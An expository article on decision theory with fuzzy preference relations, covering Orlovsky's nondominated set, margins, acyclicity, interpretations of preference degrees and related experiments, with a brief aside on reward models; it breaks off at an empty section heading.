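# Choosing One Action from Graded or Fuzzy Preferences

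## Degrees of preference and the need to act

Decision theory usually describes an agent's preferences as yes-or-no comparisons, in which the agent either regards one action as at least as good as another or does not. In a smaller literature, which grew out of fuzzy set theory in the 1970s, each comparison holds to a degree between 0 and 1. Graded preferences can describe hesitation, mixed feelings and disagreement within a group, which yes-or-no comparisons capture badly or not at all. But an agent with graded preferences still ends up taking one action, and the known rules for choosing that action differ considerably in how much of the grading they use.

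Barrett and Salles, in *Social Choice with Fuzzy Preferences*, describe a listener comparing recordings of Beethoven's *Grosse Fuge* by the Berg and Juilliard Quartets. She likes the Berg version for its energy and the Juilliard version for its poetry, so she has some preference for each over the other. Suppose that on balance she leans slightly towards the Berg, and that another hour of thought might not make her preference any clearer. If she wants to hear the piece tonight, she still has to choose one recording.

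In *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, Amartya Sen (1997) uses the term "decisional inescapability" to mean that an agent may have to choose even if it has not finished judging. Sen holds that a theory of maximizing behaviour can accommodate such choices, but that the regularities assumed in standard models of rational choice will then need significant modification.

### Crisp and fuzzy relations

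One can write a preference relation as a table with a row and a column for each action. In a **crisp relation**, the entry in row x and column y is 1 if the agent regards x as at least as good as y, and 0 otherwise. Each pair of actions has two entries, one for each direction. If one entry is 1 and the other is 0, the agent strictly prefers the action whose row contains the 1. If both are 1, the agent regards the actions as equally good, and if both are 0, it cannot compare them.

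A **fuzzy preference relation** gives each ordered pair of actions (x, y) a number R(x, y) between 0 and 1. This number is the **degree of preference**, the degree to which x is at least as good as y. Bouyssou's *Acyclic fuzzy preferences and the Orlovsky choice function* adds the convention that R(x, x) = 1, so every action is fully as good as itself, and treats crisp relations as the special case in which only 0 and 1 occur. Depending on how the numbers were obtained, a degree may measure the strength of a leaning, a level of confidence, or the share of a panel that voted for x.

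The two entries for a pair need not add up to 1. Our listener might give 0.8 to "the Berg is at least as good as the Juilliard" and 0.6 to the reverse, because each recording has a lot in its favour. The **margin** of x over y is the difference R(x, y) − R(y, x), here 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. A positive margin means there is more support for x than for y. The margin of y over x is the same number with the opposite sign.

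The margin can lose information about the two entries. It is zero both when both entries are 1 and when both are 0, although the agent has judged the actions equally good in the first case and has failed to compare them in the second. No information is lost when the two entries for each pair add up to 1, because then R(x, y) = (1 + margin)/2 and the margin determines both entries.

A **choice rule** is a procedure that takes a preference relation and a menu (the actions currently open to the agent) and returns the chosen action or actions. Bouyssou's formal version represents the need to act by requiring the rule to return at least one action from every menu, though doing nothing may be one of those actions. This requirement excludes some natural-looking definitions. For example, "choose whatever no rival beats" is not a choice rule for fuzzy relations in general because, as Bouyssou notes,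 in some tables every action has a rival that beats it.

The actions that a rule returns make up the **choice set**. If it has only one member, the agent knows what to do, but if it has several, the agent has narrowed the options but must still choose one.

### From fuzzy sets to Orlovsky's question

The mathematics comes from the Berkeley engineer Lotfi Zadeh, whose *Fuzzy Sets* (1965) dealt with classes without sharp boundaries, such as tall men or numbers much greater than 1. In ordinary set theory, an object either belongs to a set or does not. Zadeh instead gave each object a grade of membership between 0 and 1. For "numbers much greater than 1" he suggested grades of 0.01 for 5, 0.2 for 10, 0.95 for 100 and 1 for 500, and he called such an assignment precise, albeit subjective.

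Zadeh extended the idea to relations in the same paper. For the relation "much greater than", he gave the pair (10, 5) a grade of 0, the pair (100, 10) a grade of 0.7 and the pair (100, 1) a grade of 1. A fuzzy preference relation has the same form, with "at least as good as" in place of "much greater than". Zadeh insisted that a grade of membership is not a probability and that the notion is not statistical. Later users have been less strict, and many tables of graded preference hold proportions of voters. Barrett and Salles trace the idea of truth by degrees back at least to the many-valued logic that Jan Łukasiewicz introduced in 1920.

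Six years after the first paper on fuzzy sets, Zadeh (1971), in *Similarity relations and fuzzy orderings*, introduced graded versions of similarity and order. An agent must still get from an ordering to a decision, and this is harder when the ordering is graded. An agent with a crisp ranking of a finite menu can take the top option, but when the preferences are a table of degrees, it is not obvious what "the top" means.

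In *Decision-making with a fuzzy preference relation*, S. A. Orlovsky (1978) asked how an agent can choose rationally when it has only a single table of graded comparisons. In a conference chapter of the same year, *Decision-making With a Fuzzy Preference Relation in a Fuzzy Set of Alternatives*, he treated the more general problem in which the set of alternatives is also fuzzy, so an action can be available to a degree. The chapter lists only three references, the first of which is Zadeh's 1971 paper. Orlovsky's answer was the nondominated set, roughly the actions whose worst defeat by another action is smallest.

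*Problems of Decision-Making with Fuzzy Information* (Orlovski, 1983), a later working paper by the same author with the name spelled differently, explains more fully why degrees of preference are needed. It was written for the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria, whose researchers built models of environmental and economic systems. Much of what they knew about those systems came from experts, who use phrases like "a little better" and "very effective" and often find it hard to say definitely that one option is better than another. If an analyst insists on a definite answer, the expert has to approximate roughly, and the model fits the real situation less well. Using numbers between 0 and 1 lets the analyst include more of the expert's knowledge in the model.

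That is a good argument for collecting degrees of preference. It leaves open how to use them, and economists and mathematicians went on proposing answers. Barrett, Pattanaik and Salles (1990), in *On choosing rationally when preferences are fuzzy*, proposed several rules for making an exact choice from a fuzzy relation and compared them against a list of rationality criteria. Sengupta (1999), in *Choice rules with fuzzy preferences*, also asked what rule an agent with fuzzy preferences uses to make exact choices from whatever menu it faces.

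### Two places where information goes missing

**Collapse** is the loss of degrees of preference between the relation and the action. It can happen when a choice rule turns the table into a choice set, and again when the agent picks one act from that set. Distinguishing the two stages is useful because a rule can do well at one and badly at the other.

Reducing a table of preference degrees to a choice set unavoidably loses some information. With three actions, if the two entries for each pair add up to 1, the table contains three free numbers, each anywhere between 0 and 1. A choice rule can return only seven different sets (three with one member, three with two, and the whole menu). With ten actions, there are 45 free numbers and 1,023 possible choice sets. Infinitely many tables therefore lead to the same set, so nobody can recover the table from the set alone.

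The count does not measure how well a rule uses the degrees before discarding them, which is the main point of disagreement between choice rules. One rule may use only which action is ahead in each pair, so a lead of 0.02 has the same effect as a lead of 0.9. Another may weigh the leads, so enlarging one can change the choice set, even though neither rule's output contains degrees.

Barrett and Salles remark that ballot papers and election results are not vague, even if each voter had rather fuzzy preferences before settling on a crisp one. A voter who barely prefers a candidate hands in the same ballot as a voter who is devoted to that candidate.

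If the choice set has a single member, the second stage, choosing one act from the set, is trivial. But an observer can't tell from the act how close the comparison was. If the listener plays the Berg recording, for example, nobody who hears it can tell whether she preferred it slightly or overwhelmingly.

If the choice set has several members, the agent needs more than the set to choose one action. Orlovski held that the nondominated actions are either equivalent or not comparable on the basis of the relation, so the analyst has no ground for preferring one and should regard them all as potentially rational choices. Further information about the preferences might narrow the set. In an example with four options, one has the highest score, but Orlovski says that offering the decision-maker only that option would be misleading, because the decision-maker may know things that are not in the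 table.

Philosophers call taking one member of such a set without a reason *picking*. In Behavioral Scientist's interview *Cass Sunstein*, the legal scholar credits Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser with distinguishing it from *choosing*. People choose when differences in their preferences determine what they take, and they pick when they are indifferent and take something anyway, as a shopper does with identical tins on a shelf.

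Picking among identical tins is harmless. Picking among options that the agent cannot compare is less clearly so, and a choice set may contain options of either kind. *Randomization vs. Selection* shows that choosing at random between options the agent finds equally valuable does no worse than deliberately selecting one, but that systematically doing so between options the agent cannot compare can lead through a chain of decisions to a sure loss.

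Suppose an agent cannot rank a painting against either $1,000 or $1,010. It has $1,010 and can swap it for the painting, so it tosses a coin to decide, and swaps. Later it can swap the painting for $1,000, and it again tosses a coin and swaps. Each toss seemed reasonable at the time, but the agent has lost $10. It could have avoided the loss by deliberately choosing an option at each step instead of tossing a coin.

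The two stages are therefore connected. To decide whether tossing a coin is safe, the agent needs to know whether the acceptable actions are tied or incomparable, and a list of those actions does not show this. The original table may have shown it, since two tied actions have two entries of 1 and two incomparable actions have two entries of 0. A rule that reduces each pair of entries to a margin loses this distinction, because the margin is zero in both cases.

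### Reward models and policies

The problem also arises in machine learning, where a **reward model** is trained to reduce people's comparisons to one number for each response or action. Those comparisons are often simple picks of one response over another, so a degree of preference shows up only in the proportions over many picks.

A **policy** is a rule, here usually a language model, that gives each possible action a probability in a given situation. Developers train it to favour the actions that the reward model scores highly. It still produces one response at a time, even when the two best responses have almost the same score. Degrees of preference can therefore be lost between the comparisons and the scores, or between the scores and the response.

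### Two examples

Two small tables illustrate most of the differences between choice rules. Each entry is the degree to which the row action is at least as good as the column action. In both tables, the two entries for each pair of different actions add up to 1, so the margins contain all the information in the table.

**Example A**

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 1 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| **b** | 0.45 | 1 | 0.95 |
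| **c** | 0.45 | 0.05 | 1 |

| Comparison | Margin |
|---|---|
| a over b | 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10 |
| a over c | 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10 |
| b over c | 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 |

A panel of 100 judges could produce this table. Suppose 50 rank the actions a, b, c, 5 rank them a, c, b, and 45 rank them b, c, a. Then 55 judges place a above both b and c, and 95 place b above c.

Action a is slightly ahead of both b and c, and b is far ahead of c. Choice rules differ on whether b's large lead over c should count when choosing between a and b. The question cannot arise with a crisp table that records only which action is ahead in each pair, because all three leads would appear as a 1 against a 0.

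**Example B**

| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **x** | 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| **y** | 0.4 | 1 | 0.7 |
| **z** | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1 |

| Comparison | Margin |
|---|---|
| x over y | 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 |
| y over z | 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 |
| z over x | 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 |

Here x is ahead of y, y is ahead of z, and z is ahead of x. A relation is **acyclic** if no chain of positive margins returns to its start. Example A is acyclic and example B is not.

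A single panel whose members each rank all three actions could not produce example B. Any ranking of x, y and z agrees with at most two of the three statements "x over y", "y over z" and "z over x", so the three shares can add up to at most 2. In example B they add up to 2.1. The table could arise if a different panel judged each pair, or if one agent compared each pair with a different feature in mind, such as price for one pair and comfort for the next.

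If we knew only which action wins each comparison, x, y and z would be in the same position, since each beats one rival and loses to the other. Any reason to treat them differently must come from the sizes of the margins or from outside the table.

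## What a degree of preference can mean

The 100 judges in example A produced the entry 0.55 by voting. A single judge who leaned slightly towards a could have written down the same number. A choice rule would treat the two tables alike, but whether its result is sensible depends on what the number measures.

Orlovski names two sources of fuzzy preference relations. An expert may be less than certain that x is at least as good as y, or experts may disagree, in which case the analyst can use the fraction who voted for x. He also allows for several experts who each give a degree of certainty, but warns that combining their answers into one relation may be a separate problem. If three doctors put their certainty at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, for example, the average is 0.6, the same as if all three had said 0.6. A degree can also record how often one person picks x over y when asked repeatedly, or how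 much better x is than y.

Suppose a patient with a damaged knee can have surgery or physiotherapy, and the table has 0.6 for surgery over physiotherapy and 0.4 for the reverse.

| Reading | What 0.6 records |
|---|---|
| Certainty or vagueness | A doctor is 60% sure that surgery is better for this patient, or finds "surgery is better" true to degree 0.6 |
| Share | 60 of 100 patients with such a knee prefer surgery |
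| Frequency | This patient picks surgery on 6 occasions out of 10 |
| Strength | Surgery is slightly better, on a scale from 0.5 (equally good) to 1 (the largest possible difference) |

### What 0.6 would justify

If the doctor is 60% sure, what she should do depends on the stakes. Hill (2012), in *Confidence in preferences*, argues that the more important a decision is, the more confidence an agent needs in a preference before acting on it. He represents confidence by a nested family of sets of rankings. The smallest set contains the rankings the agent finds most plausible, and each larger set adds less plausible ones. More important decisions call for larger sets, and the agent relies only on comparisons that hold in every ranking in the set. If those comparisons are not enough to choose an action, the agent defers the decision. Being 60% sure might be enough to choose between two brands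 of knee support, but before an operation the doctor might want a scan or a second opinion.

The doctor also needs to know how much the patient would gain if surgery is the better treatment and lose if it is not. Suppose surgery would leave the patient 1 point better off than physiotherapy in the first case and 5 points worse off in the second. The expected advantage of surgery is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 5 = −1.4 points, so physiotherapy is the better choice even though surgery has a 60% chance of being the better treatment.

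Vagueness calls for a different response. The doctor may know exactly what each treatment would do and still find surgery only partly better, because it relieves more pain but takes longer to recover from. Asking the patient how much she minds the pain and the long recovery might help, but another scan would not.

If 0.6 is a share of patients, it gives this patient little reason to have surgery, since she may be one of the 40 who prefer physiotherapy. A clinic that can afford only one treatment might reasonably follow the majority. A clinic that has both can let each patient choose. (The people whose comparisons train a reward model can disagree in the same way.)

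If 0.6 is a frequency, the patient's first answer is weak evidence of what she wants, and the surgeon should ask again before operating. *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026) distinguishes randomness across people, who may choose differently from one another, from randomness within one person, who may choose differently when she faces the same options again. A pooled figure of 60% could mean that 60 of 100 patients always choose surgery and the other 40 never do, or that every patient chooses it with probability 0.6. Asking everyone twice would tell these cases apart. In the first case nobody would change her answer, and in the second about 48% would (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), if the two answers are independent.

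If 0.6 measures the strength of a preference, there may be no doubt or disagreement. Every patient might choose surgery every time because it is slightly better for all of them. The number is then useful for trade-offs, since a slight improvement may not be worth a six-month wait.

### Rules that suit one reading and not another

Suppose a clinic divides its patients in proportion to the degrees, sending 60% to surgery and 40% to physiotherapy. This is an excellent policy if the degrees are the shares of patients who prefer each treatment, and each patient gets the one she prefers. If the degrees are probabilities, one treatment is better for all patients with such a knee, and the clinic is 60% sure it is surgery. Dividing the patients then gives each a 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% chance of the better treatment, while sending everyone to surgery gives each a 60% chance. If the degrees are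 strengths of preference, the policy gives 40% of the patients a slightly worse treatment for no reason.

The same problem affects consistency conditions. One common condition, max-min transitivity, requires the degree of preference for x over z to be at least as high as the lower of the degrees for x over y and y over z. Hill accepts this for confidence: someone who is equally confident that x beats y and that y beats z should be at least that confident that x beats z.

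For shares, the condition can fail even if every voter is consistent. Suppose three doctors rank the options x, y, z; y, z, x; and z, x, y. Two of the three place x above y and two place y above z, but only one places x above z. The condition can also fail for certainty measured as a probability, because a single doctor might give each of these rankings a probability of one third.

Barrett and Salles give a counterexample to max-min transitivity for mixed feelings. It uses a sum of money, a slightly larger sum, and a third option that is hard to compare with either, such as the painting in the earlier example. An agent may have some preference for $1,000 over the painting and some for the painting over $1,001. Max-min transitivity would then require some preference for $1,000 over $1,001, which is absurd.

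### High degrees and small differences

A high degree of preference need not mean a large difference between the options. In the money example, Barrett and Salles give the larger sum the maximum degree over the smaller one, however small the difference. This makes sense if the degree measures how true it is that the larger sum is better, but not if it measures how much better it is. They hold that the "degree of truth" interpretation is always possible, but the "degree of intensity" interpretation only in some cases.

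Shares and frequencies also do not measure how much better one option is than another. Suppose two physiotherapy clinics are identical except that one charges £1 less. Perhaps 99 out of 100 patients would choose the cheaper one, or a single patient might choose it 99 times out of 100 and pick the other once by mistake. Either way, the entry is 0.99 and the margin is 0.98, but the patient saves only £1. A share of 0.6, by contrast, may come from 60 people who would benefit enormously from surgery and 40 whom it would badly harm.

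One reason is that some comparisons are easier than others. *Time will tell* (2018) notes that the difficulty of a choice can depend on more than the difference in utility (how good each option is for the person). It cites "moderate utility models", in which the probability of picking x over y depends on both that difference and a separate distance between the options that reflects the difficulty. The two clinics are easy to compare because they differ only in price. Surgery and physiotherapy differ in many ways, so a patient may waver between them even if one is much better for her.

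An analyst can still infer strength of preference from choice frequency, but this requires an extra assumption. *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery* (2020) treats the odds of choosing a over b, relative to the odds before the person has gathered any evidence, as the strength of the evidence for a. It calls using the same quantity for strength of preference "a key revelation assumption". If the starting odds are even, a frequency of 0.6 gives odds of 1.5, and a frequency of 0.99 gives odds of 99. On the logarithmic scale the paper also uses, the second preference is about 11 times as strong as the first. In the example of the two clinics, the preference for saving £1 would then count as very strong.

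*Measuring Choice Difficulty* (Chambers, Masatlioglu and colleagues, 2026) studies the problem more generally. In its model, a person who does not know the utilities of two options receives a signal about them and picks the option with the higher expected utility. The paper compares how random her choices are, how confident she is that she picked the better option, and how much utility she can expect. These measures are unrelated in general, so information that is better by one measure can be worse by another. For example, a person may choose less randomly and more confidently but expect less utility, because randomness and confidence depend on which option is better, whereas expected utility also depends on how much better it is.

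The measures agree in special cases. If the person is rewarded only for a correct answer, as in many experiments on perception, her confidence and her expected reward coincide, because all mistakes are equally bad. Some mistakes about a knee are worse than others, so to learn how strong a preference is, the analyst has to ask something else, such as how much the person would want to be paid to switch.

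### Degrees that nobody can rank

So far every degree has been a number, which may be too precise. Barrett and Salles quote the logician Alasdair Urquhart, who finds it extremely artificial to attach exact values to sentences such as "Picasso's *Guernica* is beautiful". They therefore also consider an ordered list of words, such as "not at all", "a little", "mildly", "much" and "definitely". An agent can still tell which of two degrees on such a list is higher, but it cannot calculate the margin between them, because "much" minus "mildly" has no meaning.

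*Rational choice based on vague preferences* (1994) also drops the assumption that any two degrees can be ranked. Degrees that can't be ranked arise naturally when an analyst combines several people's exact rankings. Suppose the analyst combines the rankings of three doctors, Anna, Ben and Carla, and defines the degree of preference for x over y as the set of doctors who prefer x. If Anna and Ben prefer surgery to physiotherapy, and Ben and Carla prefer surgery to an injection, neither set contains the other, so neither degree is higher. Both degrees would be 2/3 if the analyst used the proportion of doctors instead, but that treats Anna's and Carla's opinions as interchangeable. This is reasonable in an election, but less reasonable if Anna is a surgeon and Carla is a physiotherapist.

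The more general degrees can also explain more behaviour. The paper gives examples of exact choices that fit a vague preference of this kind but do not fit any preference whose degrees can all be ranked. However, a rule that depends on finding the largest margin or adding margins up cannot use such degrees until someone turns them into numbers.

### From choice frequencies to fuzzy degrees

An analyst can count how often people choose an option, but it is less clear how to observe a fuzzy degree. Martinetti, Montes and colleagues, in *On a Correspondence Between Probabilistic And Fuzzy Choice Functions*, therefore propose a way to calculate fuzzy degrees from choice probabilities. They convert a probabilistic choice function, which gives the probability of picking each action from every menu, into a fuzzy choice function, which gives the degree to which each action belongs to the choice set.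 The most probable action on a menu always gets a degree of 1.

Under the conditions described below, the translation also produces a fuzzy preference relation. The action that the agent picks more often is at least as good as the other to degree 1. The reverse holds to a lower degree, which depends on the choice of operator. If p is the larger probability and q the smaller, the minimum operator gives q, the product operator gives q/p, and the Łukasiewicz operator gives 1 − p + q.

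For surgery and physiotherapy, with frequencies of 0.6 and 0.4, the degree of surgery over physiotherapy becomes 1. The degree of physiotherapy over surgery becomes 0.4, 0.67 or 0.8, depending on the operator. The resulting margins can differ greatly:

| Frequencies | Margin (minimum) | Margin (product) | Margin (Łukasiewicz) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 and 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 0.60 and 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
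| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

Only the Łukasiewicz operator preserves the original margin. With the minimum operator, an exact tie gives a margin of zero, but a lead of 0.51 to 0.49 gives a margin of 0.51. A rule that uses the sizes of margins could therefore choose differently depending on the operator, even with the same frequencies.

Martinetti and colleagues prove that two conditions are enough for the translation to work with any of these operators. First, if the agent picks x more often than y from one menu, it must never pick x less often than y from another menu that contains both. Second, adding actions to a menu must not change how similar the probabilities of x and y are, which means their ratio stays constant under the product operator and their difference stays constant under the Łukasiewicz operator. If both hold, the analyst can recover the whole fuzzy choice function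 from the table of pairs, and the table satisfies a form of transitivity that matches the operator.

Ordinary choices can violate the first condition. Suppose the hospital introduces a second operation almost identical to the first, and the patient now divides her picks for surgery evenly between the two. She picks each operation with probability 0.3 and physiotherapy with probability 0.4. She is now more likely to pick physiotherapy than the original operation, though her opinion of the treatments has not changed.

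The data are also hard to collect. With ten actions there are 1,023 possible menus, and an analyst will usually have observed choices from only a few. Martinetti and colleagues suggest using their conditions to fill in the rest, but this assumes that the conditions hold instead of testing them.

The product version comes from Peter Fishburn's 1978 proposal to divide each action's probability by the highest probability on the menu. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) builds on the same work for a different purpose. It assigns each set of choice probabilities a family of yes-or-no choice rules, controlled by one parameter, and checks which of those rules are rational.

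### Experiments on imprecise preferences

Cubitt, Navarro-Martinez and Starmer (2015), in *On preference imprecision*, tested whether people report imprecise preferences consistently. They ran an experiment with 82 participants at the University of Nottingham and analysed 79 of them. Participants filled in tables comparing lotteries with sums of money that rose by £0.50 from row to row. For each sum, they could say they were sure they preferred the lottery, sure they preferred the money, or not sure. The range of "not sure" answers is the **imprecision interval**. Participants also had to mark the point at which they would switch from the lottery to the money, even if it lay inside the interval. The researchers then picked one table and one row at random and gave the participant whatever they had chosen there.

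One lottery offered a 60% chance of £35 and a 40% chance of £17. On average, participants switched at about £24.76 and reported an interval £3.73 wide. Across all 33 lotteries, an average of 87% of participants reported some imprecision.

Participants were not paid for reporting imprecision accurately, but the pattern of their answers makes it less likely that they ticked "not sure" only because the table offered that option. Intervals were about 15% of the range between the best and worst prizes for lotteries close to a sure thing, and about 25% for those furthest from certainty. When participants saw 14 of the lotteries again, the average width changed by only about half of 1%.

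The experiment also links certainty with frequency. Lotteries with wider intervals had switching points that varied more on repetition, and average width accounted for 82% of the differences in this variability across the repeated lotteries. The link remained when Cubitt and colleagues controlled for the lotteries' features, although this does not show that imprecision causes the variation. They found little evidence that imprecision explains well-known violations of expected utility theory, the standard account of choice under risk.

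*The Physics of Preference* (2023) examines similar intervals using choices. In one of its five data sets, 101 participants chose between a 70% chance of £15 and sure amounts from £4 to £12. Across the five data sets, between 73% and 98% of participants made choices consistent with an interval in which they sometimes choose the lottery and sometimes the money.

These methods show that preferences can be imprecise, but they do not produce a number such as 0.6 for one person's comparison of two options. An earlier procedure by David Butler and Graham Loomes, which Cubitt and colleagues describe, comes a little closer by offering four answers: the participant definitely prefers A, thinks she prefers A but is not sure, thinks she prefers B but is not sure, or definitely prefers B. An analyst can rank these answers, but they give no basis for recording "I think I prefer A" as 0.6 instead of 0.8.

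## The nondominated set, step by step

An agent with a table of degrees, whatever they measure, still needs a way to choose an action. Ideally it would choose one that is better than all the others, but Orlovski notes that there is generally no such action, so he looks for actions that no other action beats.

In a fuzzy table, one action can beat another to a degree, so an action can also be unbeaten to a degree, whereas in a crisp table some rival either beats it or none does. Orlovsky's rule calculates the degree to which each action on the menu is unbeaten and chooses the actions with the highest degree.

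### From the table to one number per action

Even a high entry R(x, y) leaves open that the two actions are equally good. To find out how far x is strictly better, Orlovski subtracts the opposite entry and replaces any negative result with zero:

S(x, y) = max(0, R(x, y) − R(y, x))

This is the margin of x over y if x is ahead, and 0 otherwise. The listener in the first section had entries of 0.8 for the Berg and 0.6 for the Juilliard, so the Berg is strictly better to degree 0.2 and the Juilliard to degree 0. Orlovski treats the 0.6 the two entries share as the degree to which the recordings are equivalent, so the listener's 0.8 for the Berg consists of 0.2 for "better" and 0.6 for "equivalent".

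Navarrete, Fukushima and Mine use the same formula in *A Fuzzy Preference Model in Decision Making* and defend it on intuitive grounds. If y is ahead of x, we cannot say that x is strictly preferred, so S(x, y) should be 0. If x is ahead, the size of its lead is a reasonable measure of how strict the preference is.

The next step is to negate the result. In fuzzy set theory, if a statement is true to degree 0.2, its negation is true to degree 0.8. The degree to which a rival y does *not* beat x is therefore 1 − S(y, x), and x has one such number for each rival.

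An action is unbeaten if the first rival does not beat it, and the second does not beat it, and so on through the menu. The usual fuzzy version of "and" takes the lowest of the degrees that it joins, which gives

N(x) = min over y of [1 − S(y, x)] = 1 − max over y of S(y, x)

N(x), the **nondominance degree** of x, depends only on the action's largest defeat. An action that loses to one rival by 0.3 gets 0.7, and so does an action that loses to ten rivals by 0.3 each.

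The **nondominated set** contains the actions with the highest nondominance degree. A finite list of numbers has a highest member, so on a finite menu the set always contains at least one action.

Orlovski regards the full list of nondominance degrees as the solution. The list is a fuzzy set in which each action x has membership degree N(x). The agent discards these degrees only in the last step, when it keeps the actions with the highest degree and drops the rest.

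### Both examples worked out

The margins in example A give these degrees:

| Action | Heaviest defeat | Nondominance degree |
|---|---|---|
| a | none | 1 |
| b | by a, 0.10 | 0.90 |
| c | by b, 0.90 | 0.10 |

The rule chooses a. In example B, where the margins form a cycle, every action has a defeat:

| Action | Heaviest defeat | Nondominance degree |
|---|---|---|
| x | by z, 0.6 | 0.4 |
| y | by x, 0.2 | 0.8 |
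| z | by y, 0.4 | 0.6 |

In example B, the rule chooses y even though x beats y, because every action loses to another and y loses by the least. An agent that switched from y to x because x beats y would have a stronger reason to switch from x to z, and then a reason to switch from z back to y.

The choice depends on z being available. If the menu contains only x and y, x has a nondominance degree of 1 and the rule chooses x. Adding z, which the agent does not take, changes the choice from x to y, so the agent should check that z is a real option.

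### The largest minimum margin

A simpler way to calculate the same choice is to find each action's smallest margin over any rival and choose the action whose smallest margin is largest. In example B, the smallest margins are −0.6 for x, −0.2 for y and −0.4 for z, so the choice is again y. Bouyssou calls this the Min Difference rule and notes that it always selects the same actions as Orlovsky's.

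The two rules agree because the margin of x over y is the negative of the margin of y over x. If an action loses to at least one rival, its smallest margin is the negative of its largest defeat, and adding 1 gives the nondominance degree. For y, this is −0.2 + 1 = 0.8.

If an action beats every rival, its nondominance degree can differ from 1 plus its smallest margin. In example A, the smallest margin of a is +0.10, but its nondominance degree is 1, not 1.10, because the formula for S leaves out leads. The choice is the same either way, because an action that beats every rival is the only one with a positive smallest margin and the only one with a nondominance degree of 1.

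### A definite answer to a graded question

Orlovski calls an action with a nondominance degree of 1 "unfuzzy nondominated". Orlovsky (1984) explains in *Mathematical Programming Problems with Fuzzy Parameters* that no other alternative is better than such an action to a positive degree. The action therefore has a margin of at least zero against every other action on the menu, which makes it a **pairwise winner**.

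Chanas and Zieliński (1999), in *Ranking fuzzy interval numbers in the setting of random sets*, consider these actions very important in practice because it is true to degree 1 that no other action dominates them. They conclude that these actions are undoubtedly the best. An action can be unbeaten to degree 1 even when every comparison between different actions is fuzzy. In example A, all entries for pairs of different actions lie strictly between 0 and 1, but a is still unbeaten to degree 1.

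However, an action can have a nondominance degree of 1 even when the preference for it is weak. Action a leads b by 55 judges to 45. If six of those 55 judges changed their minds about a and b only, b would lead by 51 to 49. Then b would have a nondominance degree of 1 and a would have 0.98, so the rule would select b as definitely as it now selects a.

A nondominance degree of 1 can also result from missing information. Suppose a panel compares four restaurants, but nobody knows anything about the fourth. The panel might record 0 in both directions whenever it compares the fourth restaurant with another. The fourth restaurant's margins are then all zero, so no other restaurant beats it and its degree is 1.

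Orlovski noticed this problem in a more general setting, where the analyst calculates the table from fuzzy descriptions of each action's results. If nothing is known about the results of action x, even R(x, x) is 0, while N(x) is 1. He calls such inferences "pathological" and corrects them by replacing N(x) with the smaller of N(x) and R(x, x), which lowers the unknown action's score to 0. But if the analyst sets R(x, x) = 1 for every action by convention, as Bouyssou does, the correction has no effect and the unknown restaurant still scores 1.

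A second score can help in that case. Navarrete and colleagues suggest also calculating the degree to which an action is at least as good as all the others. This score is the lowest entry in the action's row, or 0 if any rival is ahead of it. The unknown restaurant gets 1 for nondominance but 0 on this second score. Action a in example A gets 1 and 0.55. An agent that uses both scores is less likely to mistake an action that hasn't been compared with any other for one that did well in its comparisons.

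### When every menu has a pairwise winner

Example A has a pairwise winner and example B does not. Researchers worked out in stages exactly which condition guarantees one. According to Chanas and Zieliński, Orlovsky's original 1978 paper showed that max-min transitivity is enough. In 1986, Kołodziejczyk proved that a weaker condition is also enough: if x beats y and y beats z, then x beats z.

Montero and Tejada (1987), in *Fuzzy preferences in decision-making*, then proposed acyclicity, which means that no chain of positive margins returns to its start. They proved that, on a finite set, every menu has a pairwise winner if and only if the relation is acyclic. They restate this result in *A necessary and sufficient condition for the existence of Orlovsky's choice set* (1988).

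To prove that an acyclic relation leaves at least one action unbeaten, suppose an agent starts with any action on the menu and moves to a rival whenever one beats its current action. The agent can never return to an action it has left, because that would complete a cycle. Since the menu is finite, the agent must eventually stop, and it can stop only at an action that nothing beats.

Now suppose the relation has a cycle. In the menu that contains only the actions in the cycle, each action loses to the one before it, so there is no pairwise winner.

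The word "every" matters in this result. If we add to example B a fourth action that beats x, y and z, the enlarged menu has a pairwise winner even though the cycle remains. The agent has a problem only if the fourth action becomes unavailable.

None of this depends on the sizes of the margins, only on which action is ahead. The result is therefore an old theorem about crisp relations in a new form. *A class of dissimilarity semimetrics for preference relations* (2022) states the crisp version: every finite menu contains an option to which no other option is strictly preferred exactly when the relation is acyclic. (The relation must also be reflexive, meaning that every option is at least as good as itself.)

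### Two conditions that rule out cycles

An analyst can check a finite table for cycles directly. For a general theory, it is more useful to know which consistency conditions rule out cycles.

**Max-min transitivity** requires R(x, z) to be at least as large as the smaller of R(x, y) and R(y, z). Example B shows why this rules out cycles. In its cycle, x beats y with 0.6, y beats z with 0.7, and z beats x with 0.8. If the relation were max-min transitive, the last two values would require R(y, x) to be at least 0.7. But R(x, y) is 0.6, so x would no longer beat y, and the cycle would be broken.

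The same argument works for a cycle of any length. Take the smallest winning entry in the cycle. The other winning entries form a chain from the loser of that comparison back to its winner, and each is at least as large. By max-min transitivity, the loser's entry against the winner must be at least as large as the winner's entry against the loser, which contradicts the loss.

Max-min transitivity is sufficient but not necessary. Example A violates it because R(c, b) is 0.05. Since R(c, a) is 0.45 and R(a, b) is 0.55, max-min transitivity requires R(c, b) to be at least 0.45. Example A is still acyclic and has a pairwise winner on every menu.

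**Banerjee-transitivity**, which Bouyssou takes from a 1993 paper by Banerjee, uses margins instead of the entries themselves. If x's margin over y and y's margin over z are both at least zero, then x's margin over z must also be at least zero. So if x beats y and y beats z, z cannot beat x. Applying the condition repeatedly rules out longer cycles. Example A satisfies Banerjee-transitivity.

Neither condition implies the other. In the earlier example, an agent cannot compare a painting with either $1,000 or $1,010. The painting is better than each sum to degree 0, and each sum is better than the painting to degree 0, while $1,010 is better than $1,000 to degree 1 and the reverse holds to degree 0. This relation satisfies max-min transitivity but violates Banerjee-transitivity, because $1,000 has a margin of zero over the painting and the painting has a margin of zero over $1,010, but $1,000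 loses to $1,010. The relation is still acyclic, and both $1,010 and the painting are pairwise winners on the menu of all three options.

### Infinite menus

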